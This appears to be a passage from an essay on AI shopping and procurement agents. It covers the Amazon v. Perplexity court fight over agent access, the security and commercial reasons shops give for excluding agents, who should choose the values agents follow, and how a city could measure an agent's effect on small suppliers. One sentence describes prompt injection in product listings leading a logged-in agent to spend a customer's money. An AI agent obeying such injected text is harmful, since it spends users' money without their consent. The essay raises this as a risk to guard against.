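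On 10 September the appeals court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August ruling therefore stands. That ruling concerned only a temporary ban, and it sent the lawsuit back to the lower court for further proceedings.

The decision also doesn't give agents a general right to enter websites. Amazon can still set rules in its terms of service, and the same reasoning might not protect an agent that logs in from its provider's own servers. If the user is the one accessing the shop, the user might also be the one responsible for breaking its terms. The decision doesn't bind courts outside the United States.

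Shops have serious reasons to exclude agents. A shopping agent reads listings written by strangers while logged in to an account with a saved payment card, so a prompt injection could make it spend the customer's money. Screenshots of an account may reveal past orders or a home address to another company. The shop may have to handle refunds and complaints about a mistake it didn't make. It may also lose advertising income, since an agent that goes straight to a product gives the shop fewer chances to show adverts. In August, Amazon called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*.

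One argument for letting AI agents access a shop's site is that the customer already has permission to shop there. Some customers, such as a blind person facing a cluttered page, may need an agent more than others. Access also matters for competition, because a shop has little reason to have its own assistant recommend a cheaper rival. Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) records Perplexity's argument that Amazon's ban is meant to stifle AI rivals. The appeals court wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

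The security concerns justify conditions on agents more easily than a complete ban. A shop could limit how quickly agents send requests, require the customer to confirm each payment, and block agents that have caused harm. It should hold its own assistant to the same conditions, because a rule that applies only to rivals probably protects the shop's income more than security. People who shop without an agent should also be able to get the same prices as those who use one.

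### Who should choose the values

**Deployers** know their own work and can change a rule within days. But a deployer pays for fairness while outsiders receive most of the benefit, so it may choose measures that make it look good. Publishing the results for each group would help only if someone has the power to act on bad ones. A city council answers to voters, including the joiner if the workshop is in town, but a private company does not.

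Platforms can apply one rule to everyone, such as a common deadline for quotes, which no single buyer can do. But a platform that sells the top position profits from the bias it would have to correct. Its need to keep small sellers gives it a reason to limit that bias when they can leave, but much less reason when there is only one marketplace.

Legislatures can protect people who never signed a contract. Their laws are general and slow to take effect, as the delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules shows, but they don't need to settle every detail. A law could guarantee an appeal to a human and a way to trade without an agent, and let each market set the deadlines.

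Affected people notice harms that the logs don't contain. If a city's requests to a joiner stop, the joiner notices, but the city's records contain only the orders it placed. The usual objections to consulting affected people are that the best-organised groups dominate and that future suppliers can't attend. The city could pay a randomly chosen panel of suppliers and residents, which would do more to limit the influence of organised groups than to represent future suppliers.

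Ghoroghi draws on an idea from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock that people who disagree about outcomes may still agree on rules if they don't know how those rules will affect them later. Such agreement is less likely for quote deadlines, because a large supplier with a fast agent knows which rule favours it.

If the choice is left to developers, it might not be made at all. Ruan found that teams building protocols and payment systems for agents produced a lot of technical infrastructure but almost no institutions for setting or preserving values. This fits the standards the city uses, which have fields for prices and permissions but none for fairness.

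A reasonable division would let the law set minimum rights and the council set targets for its own purchases. The marketplace would apply the common rules. The panel would help choose what to measure and would see the results before the council does.

### Checking whether a written value changed anything

The council could add a sentence to its policy promising small suppliers fair access. That sentence would be evidence of what the council wants, and an auditor could confirm that it exists, but a written rule can leave behaviour almost unchanged, as the prohibition in *Institutional AI* did.

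To find out what the agent does to small suppliers, the city could introduce it in half of its departments, chosen at random. Suppose small suppliers' share of spending falls from 20 to 12 percent in those departments and from 20 to 18 percent in the others. The agent's estimated effect is:

(12 − 20) − (18 − 20) = −6 percentage points

Without the comparison, the city would blame the agent for the whole 8-point fall. With only a few departments, one large contract could produce a gap of this size, so the trial should run long enough to cover many orders.

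The city can then add the noon deadline for quotes and measure again. Small suppliers' share might recover while prices rise by 3 percent, so the council should decide beforehand how much more it is willing to pay for that recovery. Somebody who doesn't run the agent should measure the results. An annual report that lists new policies and training sessions but gives no results by group is a sign that nobody has checked.
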